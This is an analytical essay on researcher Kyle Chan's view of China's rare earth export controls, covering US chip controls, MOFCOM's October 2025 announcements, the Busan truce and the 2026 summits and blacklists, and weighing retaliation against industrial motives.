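# Kyle Chan on rare earths and China's countermeasures in the technology war

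## Who Kyle Chan is, and why rare earths entered the dispute over chips

Kyle Chan is an American sociologist who studies how the Chinese state builds industries. He is a fellow at the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, and writes High Capacity, a newsletter on Chinese technology and industrial policy (government efforts to steer money, land and know-how towards chosen industries). Since 2025 some of his work has dealt with rare earths, 17 metallic elements used in magnets, lasers, chipmaking equipment and weapons.

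Chan came to rare earths through the wider dispute between the United States and China over technology. The United States restricts the sale to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. China refines most of the world's rare earths, and its government has placed export controls on them, which forbid sales abroad or require a government licence for them. Chan sees these controls as countermeasures to the US restrictions, and he thinks the controls will outlast the dispute that led to them.

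### From railways to industrial policy

Chan grew up in Los Angeles, the child of immigrants from Hong Kong. His Brookings staff page, *Kyle Chan*, lists degrees from the University of Chicago and the London School of Economics and a doctorate from Princeton. In *Meet new fellow Kyle Chan, China technology expert*, he told Hass, the director of Brookings' China center, that after college he had volunteered in Delhi for a few months and worked in management consulting. He then went back to university to find out why China and India, with similar ambitions, worked so differently.

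His early research compared railway building in the two countries and drew on two years of fieldwork, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Kyle Chan*. He was interested in how China learned to make high-speed trains more than in the engineering itself. Foreign train makers, under pressure to form joint ventures with Chinese manufacturers, shared their technology. Specialised laboratories studied the designs, and the Chinese firms then developed their own models. Chan told Hass that he later recognised the same pattern in solar cells, telecom equipment, AI and semiconductors.

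Until Brookings hired him in October 2025, Chan was a postdoctoral researcher in Princeton's sociology department and an adjunct researcher at RAND, a policy research organisation. In February 2025 he testified before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress. The USCC's *Kyle Chan Bio* (2025) lists his subjects as industrial policy, clean technology, infrastructure and development. Minerals are not on that list, so it is fair to treat Chan as an industrial policy researcher who came to rare earths late, not a specialist in mining or metals.

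He started High Capacity because he thought public discussion of Chinese industrial policy had become oversimplified, "if not outright distorted", as he put it in The Wire China's *Kyle Chan on What We Need to Know About China’s Industrial Policy* (2025). In his view, it is a mistake to look only at subsidies or to picture a single plan rolled out from Beijing. The central government mostly signals what it wants, and local governments compete to supply it. This competition wastes a great deal of money, produces gluts, and leaves firms with thin margins or none, but some of those firms become very hard for foreigners to beat.

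### What Chan has written on rare earths and countermeasures

Chan has written little about rare earths. His newsletter, High Capacity, had run to 34 issues by the middle of 2026, according to Reletter's *High Capacity*, an entry in a newsletter directory. Personal Learnings' *High Capacity*, a reader's annotated index, summarises 19 of the issues, and only one of those is mainly about rare earths. He also wrote a commentary of about 330 words for Brookings. His Brookings staff page names 16 news outlets that often quote him, so he has probably made scattered remarks on rare earths in the press as well. Still, a reading of China's strategy based on one newsletter post and three paragraphs is a sketch that leaves out many details.

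The earliest relevant post appeared on 8 November 2024, just after Donald Trump's election victory. According to the summary in Personal Learnings, Chan expected China to act cautiously in a second trade war because it had learned from the first how lopsided the contest was and because American chip sanctions could hurt it badly. He disagreed with analysts who foresaw aggressive retaliation, but his prediction proved wrong within months. China's responses kept surprising hawks in Washington too, as Liu (2025) observed in *China's Long Economic War*.

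Chan's later writing can be read as a correction of that forecast. On 14 February 2025 he published a post on why foreign firms help to create their future Chinese competitors, with magnets as one example. "Double-edged swords in the US-China Cold War" followed on 25 April, three weeks after China's first controls on rare earths. It covers critical minerals, the raw materials that an economy needs and whose supply could easily fail. According to Personal Learnings' summary, Chan argues that every coercive tool also hurts the country that uses it, and that the "balance of pain" is what counts. He sorts the available tools by whether they hurt one side more or wreck both.

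Chan spoke to The Wire China just after the two governments had cut that spring's tariffs. He concluded that in bargaining, financial markets had shown how much damage Washington could stand, while China's government could keep its own limits secret.

The only post directly about rare earths, "China's emerging export control regime", is dated 18 October 2025, nine days after China announced its widest controls. In it, again according to Personal Learnings, Chan argued that the controls were more than a bargaining chip and were part of a long effort to build a "unified export control system" modelled on American tools. He also thought the system was blunt and understaffed, so it could do enormous damage but could not target it. The Brookings commentary came after Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan on 30 October.

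Other pieces supply the argument about chips and leave rare earths at the edge or out of it altogether:

- A post of 19 March 2025 introduces a translated Chinese essay on older, less advanced chips, which American controls had largely left alone.
- "Huawei the Hydra", of 2 May 2025, reviews a book on the Chinese telecom company and raises the possibility that US controls forced the breakthroughs they were meant to prevent.
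- The interview in The Wire China, several thousand words long, has Chan's plainest statement on chip policy.
- A post of 19 December 2025, Chan, in *US-China recoupling in an age of decoupling*, concerns the forces that keep drawing American and Chinese firms together. The conversation in the Sinica Podcast's *Kyle Chan on the Great Reversal* starts partly from that essay and touches on chokepoints, the stages of a supply chain that so few suppliers control that they can stop everything after them.
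- An essay in *Foreign Affairs* deals with China's use of carrots and sticks in general. The digest entry ThinkTankWeekly's *China Is Winning by Waiting* (2026) dates it to 27 February.
- Congressional testimony of 16 April, Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, is about AI.

Chan told The Wire China that America's chip controls were "a good idea" and that Washington should keep and expand them. But he complained that it had used them bluntly, without thinking enough about how China would respond or which kinds of Chinese self-reliance they would speed up. He told Hass that the United States could slow China down for a while but would have to out-innovate it in the long run.

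### From ore to magnet

Rare earths are fairly common in the ground, but they occur together and are so chemically similar that separating them is slow and polluting.

Hard-rock mines crush the ore and concentrate its rare earth minerals. (Many heavy rare earths come from clays instead, and miners wash them out with a salt solution.) A processing plant then dissolves the concentrate in acid or alkali, which leaves a liquid with all the elements mixed together. To separate them, the plant stirs the liquid with an organic solvent that takes up some elements slightly more readily than others. One pass separates them very little, so the plant repeats the process through long rows of tanks, often hundreds of them, until single elements are pure enough to turn into oxides.

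Another plant reduces the oxide to metal, usually by passing an electric current through a bath of molten salt. For the most common strong magnet, the magnet maker melts neodymium with iron and boron, grinds the alloy to a fine powder, presses the powder in a magnetic field so that the grains line up, and bakes it solid. Small amounts of the heavy rare earths dysprosium and terbium let the magnet keep its strength when hot. That is why, as the 2026 briefing *From Industrial Policy to Coercion* explains, electric car motors, wind turbines, guided munitions and fighter jets depend on them, mostly with no commercial substitute.

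China's position gets stronger at each step down this chain. The Atlantic Council's *Mapping China’s strategy for rare earths dominance* (2025) puts China's share at a third of the world's reserves, more than half of mining, 90 percent of separation and refining, and a still larger share of magnets. A new mine in another country therefore does little by itself to reduce China's control. If the mine's owner has no separation plant, it has to sell the concentrate to a firm that does, usually a Chinese one.

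Such plants are hard for other countries to build, partly because Chinese processing draws on decades of practice, according to a commentary in the Taipei Times (2025). In December 2023 the Chinese government moved to protect this know-how by banning the export of extraction, separation and magnet-making technology. Pollution is another obstacle. The Mountain Pass mine in California had to stop refining in 2002 after a toxic waste spill, while looser rules let production in China grow at far lower cost.

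Chinese miners and refiners supply so much of the market that they can keep prices low enough to put off investors elsewhere, according to The Sun Malaysia's *Chips for rare earths is US-China circuit breaker*. The article also reports that annual profit fell 90 percent at Australia's Lynas, the largest producer outside China. Lynas blamed expansion costs and disappointing output, so the drop is better evidence of how hard the business is than of the effect of Chinese pricing.

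Accounts differ on whether anyone planned all this. *From Industrial Policy to Coercion* describes four decades in which Chinese industrial policy deliberately sought resource monopolies that the state could use as weapons. Chan, writing about Chinese industry in general, credits persistence with a stable list of technologies rather than a master plan, according to Personal Learnings' summary of his March 2026 post. On that view, a chokepoint can be a by-product of overbuilding and thin margins, and the government may discover its uses only later. If the state had instead been preparing the weapon for decades, the 2025 controls would not need an American provocation to explain them.

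### What the chip controls restrict

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced semiconductors and the equipment for making them, which China Leadership Monitor ranks as the administration's most significant action against China. The chip restrictions mainly concern the powerful processors that train and run AI systems. Within a year, the US Commerce Department changed the criteria for which chips firms may sell. The October 2023 version, as Rhodium Group's *All In* explains, considers a chip's raw computing power and its computing power relative to its physical size. The second test catches small but very dense chips that would fall below a limit on total power but that a buyer could use in larger numbers. An update in December 2024 added high-bandwidth memory, a fast type of memory that AI chips need, and more chipmaking machines, according to CSIS's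 *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*. The official aim, according to the Swedish Institute of International Affairs' *China’s mineral export restrictions* (2025), is to keep the American lead in civilian and military information technology and contain China's development in those fields.

China could not retaliate in kind because its chip industry trailed badly at the leading edge. Chan told The Wire China that the gap in the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, was perhaps a decade or more. But China did have a grip on materials. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) compares the two countries' positions to places on a river, with China upstream, able to dam the flow of minerals and intermediate goods, and the United States downstream, guarding the finished technology and intellectual property. Rare earths suit the upstream position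 unusually well because the industries that need them include chipmaking and American weapons manufacturing.

China had used other materials in this way before rare earths. In August 2023 its Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) put controls on gallium and germanium, which are used in semiconductors and fibre optics. Chou, in *China’s Bureaucratic Playbook*, treats this as a response to tighter American limits on chips. By 2026, according to Teer (2026) in *Dismantling China’s Supply-Chain Weapon*, the list had grown to gallium, rare earths and at least seven other materials.

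The link to chips is less clear for rare earths. The Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* presents China's mineral controls as a reaction to American controls on advanced computing. But China imposed its first rare earth controls in April 2025, two days after Trump announced sweeping tariffs, and Chou names the tariffs as the cause. Chan's wording covers both explanations, since he writes of Chinese responses to every kind of American pressure, from tariffs and port fees to export controls.

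Chan's first main claim is that China uses its rare earth controls to push back against American measures, mainly to stop new ones, and that its government has learned from the results that pushing back works. His second is that retaliation by both sides has helped China build an export control regime, for rare earths and much else, that no truce will undo.

The two parts need different evidence. Controls that served only as retaliation should closely follow American measures and end once the United States backs down. A lasting regime should have a basis in Chinese law that predates the 2025 dispute, and much of it should stay in force after the two presidents reach a deal.

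## What the rules say, and what their timing shows about retaliation

Between July 2023 and October 2025, MOFCOM announced the controls that matter most for Chan's argument in six steps. The table pairs each step with the American measure that came before it.

| Chinese measure | American step before it | What it answered |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023: licences for gallium and germanium | Chip controls, October 2022 | Chip controls |
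| December 2023: ban on exporting rare earth processing and magnet-making technology | Tighter chip controls, October 2023 | No clear trigger |
| 3 December 2024: ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | More chip controls, 2 December 2024 | Chip controls |
| 4 February 2025: licences for tungsten, tellurium, bismuth, molybdenum and indium | Extra 10 percent tariff on Chinese goods, same day | Tariffs |
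| 4 April 2025: licences for seven medium and heavy rare earths | Sweeping tariffs, 2 April 2025 | Tariffs |
| 9 October 2025: wider controls on rare earths, foreign-made goods, know-how, batteries and superhard materials | Affiliates Rule, 29 September 2025 | Export controls |

China's December 2024 ban is the clearest case of retaliation for chip controls. The US Commerce Department had restricted 24 types of chipmaking equipment and made 140 additions to the Entity List, its blacklist of foreign organisations that need a licence to buy American technology. China announced its ban within 24 hours (Trivium China, 2024), though the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review also named a second grievance, a $1.99 billion arms sale to Taiwan. The timing is weaker evidence of retaliation for China's 2023 controls on gallium and germanium, because the American chip controls were already nine months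 old.

China imposed both measures of early 2025 in response to U.S. tariffs. Combs (2025) testified to the USCC that China's tariffs could not do as much damage as America's, so it added other tools to make up the difference. Mineral controls hurt the target while doing comparatively little harm to China.

Of the rare earth measures, only the October package was a response to American export controls, and the US rule that prompted it was not specifically about chips.

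### The Affiliates Rule

Until September 2025, the Entity List's restrictions did not automatically apply to companies owned by the organisations on it. The Affiliates Rule extended them to any company at least half owned by parties on the Entity List or on a separate list of military end users, as LexBlog explains. Indirect and combined stakes both count, so if one blacklisted firm owns 30 percent of a company and another owns 20 percent, the company faces the same restrictions as its owners.

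Chinese officials objected to the timing as well as the content. American and Chinese negotiators had met in Madrid on 14 and 15 September. Afterwards Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, promised no new technology restrictions, according to Geopolitechs (2025), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. The Commerce Department added 11 Chinese entities to its list on 16 September and issued the Affiliates Rule 13 days later. About an hour later, a MOFCOM spokesperson called the rule "extremely egregious" and promised "necessary measures".

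### How Announcement 61 covers goods made abroad

MOFCOM's Announcement 61, an extraterritorial rule, was the most far-reaching of the October measures. It would have required a foreign company to apply to MOFCOM before selling certain goods to a customer in another foreign country. Most of it was due to start on 1 December 2025, but the Busan truce suspended it before then.

The rule covers goods on a list of rare earth metals and alloys, permanent magnets and sputtering targets (pieces of material from which chipmakers deposit very thin films). A listed item can need a licence for any of these reasons:

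- A foreign factory made the magnet or target, and listed rare earths from China account for at least 0.1 percent of its value.
- A foreign factory made the item with Chinese technology for mining, separating, refining or recycling rare earths, or for making magnets.
- The item itself came from China, wherever it is now.

If the threshold of 0.1 percent applies to the value of the whole device, 10 dollars' worth of Chinese dysprosium or terbium in its magnets would be enough to bring a 10,000-dollar foreign-made device under the rule. Interpretations differ on whether it does. The introduction to the English translation of China's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) says that the controls apply to devices and components containing such magnets. The law firm Jones Day's guide, *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025), applies the threshold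 only to the magnets and targets. On that reading, five cents' worth of Chinese rare earths would bring a 50-dollar magnet under the rule, though perhaps not the finished device. On either reading, hardly any listed magnet made with Chinese dysprosium or terbium would fall below the threshold.

MOFCOM would in principle refuse licences for sales to foreign militaries, to companies on China's control and watch lists, and to any subsidiary in which such a company holds 50 percent or more.

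When reviewing what buyers will do with the goods, MOFCOM would decide case by case on applications connected with logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, memory chips with 256 or more layers, the equipment and materials for making either, and AI with possible military uses. (Smaller nanometre figures mean more advanced chips.) This clause gives officials discretion over each shipment but does not ban sales to chipmakers. The discretion matters because lithography machines need magnets that stay strong when hot, and manufacturers line the chambers of etching machines with yttrium compounds. Geopolitechs cites a report that ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, was lobbying its own government and Washington for help.

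### How closely the rules match America's

Most of these rules follow an American model. Under its *de minimis* rule, the US also claims authority over foreign products that contain enough controlled American content. Under the foreign direct product rule, it claims authority over some products that contain no American parts, if a factory made them with American technology or equipment. Washington used that rule against Huawei and later to keep advanced AI chips made in Taiwan out of China.

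The usual American threshold, however, is much higher, at 25 percent. The 10,000-dollar device would need 2,500 dollars' worth of controlled American content to be covered, compared with 10 dollars' worth of Chinese rare earths under China's rule. This comparison slightly understates the reach of US controls, because the foreign direct product rule has no such value threshold. Geopolitechs calls China's technical limits for chips almost identical to the American ones. That is right for logic chips, but the US rule of October 2022 set the memory threshold at 128 layers, while China's is 256.

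People who have compared the two systems disagree about which is harsher. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) objects that China's controls cover many commercial goods regardless of military use. Cui Fan, a trade specialist at a Beijing university, argues in Geopolitechs' *Chinese Top Trade Expert* that China's response was reciprocal and more restrained than the American system. Cui has a good case on the ownership clause, which copies the Affiliates Rule but applies it only to rare earth items. However, the 0.1 percent threshold is hard to call restrained.

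China had tried to control sales between other countries before October. According to South Korean press reports that Geopolitechs cites, the Chinese government sent letters to Korean makers of transformers, batteries, displays and other goods after the April controls. It told them to stop selling equipment containing Chinese heavy rare earths to the US military and its contractors. The US Commerce Department uses similar letters to restrict individual companies without publishing a rule.

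### Know-how and the people who have it

Announcement 62, published the same day, requires a licence to export technology for any stage from mining to making magnets, for recycling, and for installing, repairing or upgrading the production lines. Licensing a patent, joint research, consulting and employment can all count as exports. A catch-all clause also covers unlisted items. For example, a Chinese firm needs a licence to sell an ordinary pump if it knows that the buyer will use the pump to separate rare earths abroad.

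The rule also applies to people. Chinese citizens and companies need a licence to give "substantial assistance or support" to rare earth work abroad, according to ChemRadar's *China Imposes a Series of Rare Earth Export Controls*. A Chinese engineer at an Australian or Malaysian separation plant would apparently need MOFCOM's permission to keep working there. In 2022 the Biden administration put a similar restriction on Americans who helped Chinese factories make advanced chips. The rule exempts basic research, ordinary patent applications and technology already in the public domain, according to ReConnect China, a project at the University of Vienna. But anyone who publishes controlled know-how without a licence faces penalties.

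The two announcements work together. If a magnet factory in Vietnam bought all its rare earths from Australia but relied on Chinese magnet-making technology, Announcement 61 would still cover its magnets, so opening a new mine outside China would not get around the rule.

Much of Announcement 62 repeated the December 2023 ban, which already covered the main processes under China's Foreign Trade Law. The October rule moved the controls on this know-how into the national security system, widened them to cover services and people, and tied them to goods made abroad.

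### Batteries, engineers and India

Battery technology followed a similar course. In July 2025, during a pause in the tariff war, China put export controls on the technology for making lithium iron phosphate cathodes, a type of positive electrode common in cheaper electric cars. The restriction applies worldwide (Kartik, *Chinese wall stumps hunt for high-end battery tech*, 2025), and it came just as several Indian companies were looking for Chinese partners. In October China added controls on high-performance batteries, cathode and graphite materials, and the equipment for making them. The Takshashila Institution, in *India’s Options amid Chinese Export Curbs on Battery-related Technologies* (2025), expected those controls to halt partnerships such as the one between India's Amara Raja and China's Gotion.

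Chan had written about this kind of restriction before the tariff war began in earnest. In *China is trying to reshape global supply chains*, a newsletter post of 28 February, Chan (2025) argued that the Chinese government was steering where its manufacturers built factories abroad. It rewarded friendly countries such as Hungary and Brazil with investment and discouraged investment in others. It also held back key technology for batteries, electric cars, lithium extraction and rare earth processing, so that the new supply chains would still depend on China. Chan pointed out that this reversed China's old practice of trading access to its market for foreign technology.

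Chan's most striking case was India, where Foxconn, which assembles iPhones for Apple, seemed unable to bring in Chinese workers and equipment. He also cited reports that China had blocked solar manufacturing equipment and held up tunnel boring machines at customs, and he wrote that the Chinese government had told Chinese carmakers not to invest in India. He thought India's rapid progress had alarmed Chinese policymakers. Its share of iPhone production had risen from 1 percent in 2021 to 14 percent in 2024. Japan and South Korea had also guarded their best technology when they moved factories abroad, but Chan thought China differed in its willingness to "actively undermine" another country's industrial development.

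The evidence for China's curbs on India is patchy because no one published a rule. The Star's *China’s export ban on engineers and equipment disrupts manufacturing overseas* (2025) relied on unnamed sources for its account of the delays at Foxconn. The South China Morning Post reported that officials had given the guidance verbally, and that it was unclear why Foxconn later sent Chinese staff home from India. It also reported that the guidance covered Southeast Asia, whereas Chan thought that region had escaped the curbs.

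If the reports are right, "countermeasure" may not be the right word for China's actions toward India, which had not placed chip controls on China. American tariffs may have contributed indirectly by giving companies a reason to leave China, but Chan's explanation was that China wanted to slow down a competitor.

### The dispute over motive

By the autumn Chan was emphasizing retaliation. Chan (2025), in *What happened when Trump met Xi*, wrote that China had retaliated with an "expanded toolkit" of measures, many mirroring American ones. In his account, Chinese leaders had hoped the Madrid talks would bring a lasting truce but grew frustrated as new American restrictions appeared, and the Affiliates Rule, which would have covered thousands more companies, brought the dispute to a crisis.

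The ownership clause in Announcement 61 is the best evidence for this. No earlier Chinese export control had contained a 50 percent rule, according to Jones Day, and this one appeared ten days after the American version. MOFCOM's spokesperson presented the October measures partly as a response to the Affiliates Rule, according to Mayer Brown. The other official reason was that foreign companies had passed Chinese rare earths to military users. The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, gave only the security explanation and denied that the controls targeted any country, according to ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Export Controls*. That denial is hard to reconcile with a clause so plainly modelled on a rule Washington had just issued.

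But officials probably did not write the rest of the package in those ten days. Most of those days fell in China's National Day holiday, and MOFCOM published on the first working day afterwards. The package ran to seven announcements with detailed technical lists, and Announcement 61 needed the approval of the State Council, China's cabinet. Its legal basis, Article 49 of the regulations on dual-use goods, dates from 19 October 2024, before Trump won re-election. Most likely, MOFCOM had most of the text ready, added the ownership clause late and chose when to publish. Ren Yi, a popular Chinese commentator whom Geopolitechs quotes, similarly argued that a system like this takes years to build and has to be ready before anyone needs it. Ren also described its use in October as "training" for the United States, which would learn to expect pain whenever it imposed sanctions during talks.

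Henry Farrell, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, emphasizes how China's methods have changed. China used to apply pressure through unexplained delays and informal blockages, and now it has written rules that deliberately copy America's. Farrell sees a precedent even for China's demand that companies applying for licenses provide detailed information, because the Biden administration pressed chipmakers in 2021 to hand over data on their inventories and customers. This fits Chan's remark about mirroring, but it is little evidence of China's motive. A government might copy a rival's tool to punish the rival, or because it had seen how well the tool worked and had its own uses for it.

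Several analysts think China had its own uses for the controls. CSIS's *The Hidden Risk of Rising U.S.-PRC Tensions* argued before the October package that they were part of a wider shift towards using exports as a weapon, not just short-term responses. The New York Times' *China's Rare Earth Restrictions Aim to Beat U.S. at Its Own Game* cites analysts who trace China's efforts to use supply chains as weapons to well before the chip controls. China had already cut off rare earth exports to Japan during a maritime dispute in 2010. Chou thinks the controls are an attempt to make foreign carmakers more dependent on production in China, the opposite of what American tariffs were meant to achieve. The technology ban of December 2023, the battery controls of July 2025 and the curbs on India all fit this industrial explanation better than retaliation.

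China's long-standing industrial ambition cannot by itself explain the timing of the mineral controls, though. As ChinaTalk's *China's Rare Earths Chokehold* points out, China already dominated rare earth refining during the trade war of 2019 and 2020, yet it imposed no rare earth export controls on the United States then. It first required licences for rare earth exports two days after the tariffs of April 2025.

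China may also have been bargaining, which differs from retaliation in that its aim is to gain an advantage at the next meeting. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University told The New York Times that Chinese officials wanted to show their leverage before Trump and Xi met. The start date of the October curbs on artificial graphite and diamonds also suggests bargaining. Cash reported for Reuters that it was 8 November, a day before the tariff truce was due to expire.

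Dates are good evidence of what prompted a Chinese announcement when it came a day or two after a major American step. They are less useful for the autumn of 2025, when the United States was acting so often that almost any Chinese announcement would have come soon after an American one. They can also mislead when one government pre-empts the other, as Chan's essay "Double-edged swords" says each side sometimes did. Before Washington stopped the sale of Nvidia's H20 chip, for instance, China issued energy-efficiency rules that would in effect have shut the chip out. From the dates alone, the American ban would look like a response to those rules.

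Whether Announcement 61 was retaliation depends more on when it was drafted than on when it was published. If MOFCOM had a full text before the Affiliates Rule, the American rule affected when China acted and perhaps one clause, but not the decision to build the licensing system. The New York Times reported that it was unclear when Chinese officials had begun work on the system.

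## What the negotiations of 2025 and 2026 show: does pushing back pay?

The dates leave China's motives uncertain, but the record of its bargaining with Washington gives a better idea of what its controls achieved. Soon after the Busan meeting, Chan wrote that China had learned a lesson there: "It pays to push back." His argument goes like this:

- The Trump administration kept looking for new ways to press China, and went far beyond tariffs to export controls, port fees, visa restrictions and sanctions.
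- China answered with a wider set of its own measures and found out which ones worked best on Washington. Chan mentions soybean purchases and a deal over the video app TikTok, but he calls rare earth controls the "ace of spades".
- China's main goal is to stop the United States from adding new measures, whether tariffs, fees, sanctions or export controls.
- Busan ended in a retreat by both sides, so it validated the strategy of hitting back hard.

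Chan says that China's use of rare earths as leverage worked twice. He most likely means in the spring of 2025, when China's first rare earth controls led into talks in Geneva and London, and again in October. Mira Rapp-Hooper, writing in the same Brookings collection, says that in June Washington promised China an indefinite pause on new technology export controls. The promise lasted about three months, until the Affiliates Rule, so China's first success gave it only brief relief from new controls.

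Chan's claim is about what China's leaders learned, and that lesson could be wrong. Xi may believe that rare earths forced Trump to retreat even if Trump would have retreated anyway. China's later behaviour is evidence that Xi believes it, but the terms of the truce are better evidence of whether he is right.

### What each side suspended

The Busan truce consisted mostly of one-year suspensions, plus some Chinese purchases and a cut in American tariffs.

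| | Suspended or reduced | Still in force |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The Affiliates Rule; port fees on Chinese ships; part of the 2025 tariffs | Chip controls; second-term tariffs of up to about 20 percent |
| China | The October 2025 controls; its answer to the port fees; the near-total ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | Licences for seven rare earths, from April 2025; licences for gallium and germanium, from 2023 |

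China also promised to buy 25 million tons of American soybeans a year for three years and to do more to curb the trade in fentanyl ingredients.

The two governments published separate accounts of the deal, which Hass thought differed most on rare earths. The White House announced that China would "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls on them. China's account was much vaguer and has proved more accurate. More than a year later, exporters still need a licence for each sale of the seven rare earths on the April 2025 list, including dysprosium and terbium, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

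The truce removed the controls that had not yet taken effect and left in place those already in force. American companies buying magnet materials in December 2025 faced roughly the same Chinese rules as they had in September.

### Who gained

Jonathan Czin, a former CIA officer who works with Chan at Brookings, compared the outcome with the situation when Trump returned to office in January 2025. China was then buying American soybeans and cooperating to some extent on fentanyl, and it had no licensing system for rare earths. Ten months later, Washington had cut tariffs and shelved one of its export control rules in exchange for renewed soybean purchases, renewed cooperation on fentanyl and a pause in the newest rare earth controls. Czin concluded that the United States was no better off than at the start of the year.

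By the same comparison, China did not do very well either. In January 2025 its exports faced none of Trump's second-term tariffs, and after Busan they still faced tariffs of up to about 20 percent. The chip controls were all still in place. China was better off than in early October 2025, when the Affiliates Rule was new and Trump was threatening more, but it had not regained its position from the start of the year. Bruegel, a research institute in Brussels, judged China's gains limited, which seems right when they are measured from January.

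Robin Brooks, an economist at Brookings, thinks China escalated from weakness rather than confidence. Hass gives this some support, since he thinks Chinese leaders wanted a truce partly to relieve pressure on them to change their economic model and to buy time for technological self-reliance. But weakness in the wider economy is compatible with Chan's argument, because a government in a weak position with one very strong source of leverage has good reason to use it early and can still win that round of negotiations.

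Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations is closer to Chan, since he thinks the détente over export controls favours China. There is good reason to expect this, because buyers get around chip controls by setting up subsidiaries, using smugglers or renting computing power abroad, and officials have to keep closing the gaps. A freeze on new rules lets the gaps grow. China's licensing of heavy rare earths needs less upkeep as long as nearly all the separation plants are in China.

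Kari Heerman, another Brookings contributor, was more worried about the precedent. Washington had suspended the Affiliates Rule in a deal that also covered soybeans, which she thought showed that national security measures were negotiable in trade deals. If she is right, China gained more than the suspension of one rule, because its negotiators can ask for the next security measure to be suspended too.

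### Rare earths or Trump's wish for a deal

Trump badly wanted an agreement. He rated the Busan meeting 12 on a scale of 0 to 10, and the White House called the result a "massive victory". He was also planning a visit to Beijing. So he might have suspended the Affiliates Rule in return for soybean purchases alone.

In 2018 Trump lifted a crippling export ban on ZTE, a Chinese telecom company, after Xi asked for help. China had no rare earth controls against the United States at the time. The ZTE case shows that Trump was willing to negotiate over export controls years before Busan, although Czin writes that they had been non-negotiable until then.

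By Chan's own account, China was using soybeans, TikTok and rare earths as levers in the same talks, so it is also impossible to tell from one bargain how much each contributed. The spring truces help only a little, because very high tariffs on both sides were hurting both economies then.

Two details favour the rare-earth explanation. Hass reports that Trump and his team argued that they needed several years to end American dependence on Chinese rare earths and magnets, so American officials were treating the dependence as a reason to buy time. The concessions also matched closely. Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year, and China suspended for the same period the package it had issued ten days after that rule. Trump's eagerness can explain why there was a deal, but not why those two measures were exchanged for each other. A sceptic could reply that the newest measures are the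 easiest to drop because few companies have adapted to them.

The most likely explanation is that China's rare earth controls led the United States to suspend the Affiliates Rule, and that Trump's wish for a deal made the suspension easier to win. The same controls might have led to a longer fight with a president who cared less about summits.

### The Beijing summit of May 2026

Trump went to Beijing on 14 and 15 May 2026. Four days later Chan discussed the visit with Czin, Hass and their colleague Patricia Kim in a Brookings podcast, *What Beijing got from the Trump-Xi summit* (2026). His one-word description of the summit was "modest". He pointed out that a year earlier the two countries had been in a trade war that was spreading to technology and supply chains, and by that standard things had gone smoothly. But Trump had brought chief executives who each had problems to solve in China,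 and Chan saw little sign that any of these had been resolved.

Hass asked why China had been so stingy. Chan replied that China "didn't feel like they needed to give a win". In his view, Chinese leaders thought they had substantial leverage and wanted to look like equals rather than people asking for a favour. He thought they were content to make no move on stable long-term supplies of rare earths and magnets and see what the United States did next. He also noted that China was willing to push back over American sanctions on Chinese refineries.

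The official accounts of the summit fit this. The American account said China would address rare earth shortages, while the Chinese account did not mention rare earths, as Kim noted.

Chan's remarks in May describe China withholding something that Washington wanted, a different tactic from the retaliation against a new American rule that he saw at Busan. ThinkTankWeekly's brief summary of the *Foreign Affairs* essay "China Is Winning by Waiting" describes similar patience, with China avoiding direct confrontation while American soft power erodes and the priorities of US allies shift. The two tactics can work together, since retaliation discourages new measures and the licensing system lets China release supplies slowly between rounds.

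Waiting is also less burdensome than retaliating, and it gives the other side less to object to. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, said in November that China had learned to keep its promises step by step rather than all at once, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026).

The summit mainly produced a board of trade, a board of investment and the phrase "constructive strategic stability". Chan hoped the boards might replace one-off negotiations that flare up and then have to be calmed down, though he conceded that they might be an empty gesture. Czin thought the phrase was a trap because the United States would eventually take some step it considered necessary, such as a new export control, and China could then tell other countries that the Americans had broken the agreement.

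Chan's own worry was that one government might do something it considered routine and the other might misread it as an escalation. He thought the relationship remained a contest with "landmines" in it and that no slogan would change this.

Chan predicted the diplomacy less accurately. When Hass asked how often the two leaders would meet in 2026, Chan did not expect much beyond Xi's visit to Washington in September. The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November and planned a fourth meeting for December in Miami. Frequent summits may restrain both sides, because neither wants to spoil the next one.

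### The blacklists of June 2026

The first clash came within weeks, when Washington added 80 companies to its list of firms it says help the Chinese military, among them the carmaker BYD and the technology companies Alibaba and Baidu. On 22 June MOFCOM put ten American companies on its export control list, and the Chinese government barred dozens more from public procurement, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *China imposes export controls on 10 US companies*.

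Global Times' *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026) reports that a MOFCOM spokesperson said the listings were a response to the American list. China Economic Review's *Tit for tat* (2026) describes them as largely symbolic, because most of the ten are defence firms that were unlikely to do business in China anyway. That is probably true of the drone makers. It is less clearly true of two others: MP Materials, which owns the Mountain Pass mine, and USA Rare Earth, which is trying to build an American supply chain from mine to magnet.

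The listing forbids Chinese exporters to sell the ten companies any dual-use goods, a category that includes the seven rare earths on the April 2025 list. Most American buyers need a licence to get dysprosium from China, but these two companies now can't buy it at all unless MOFCOM approves an exception for special needs. The listing could also cut them off from controlled Chinese processing equipment. The harm depends on how much the two firms still relied on Chinese suppliers.

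The ban applies to people and organisations anywhere in the world that might pass on Chinese-made dual-use goods. Although China had suspended Announcement 61, it could still restrict sales between foreigners by naming the buyer. This is good evidence for Chan's second claim, that the export control system would survive a truce.

The episode also mildly supports the first. China retaliated quickly, and it responded to a blacklist with its own blacklists instead of bringing back the October controls. But retaliation alone doesn't explain the choice of names. MOFCOM included the two companies most closely associated with an American alternative to Chinese rare earths, which also served an industrial purpose.

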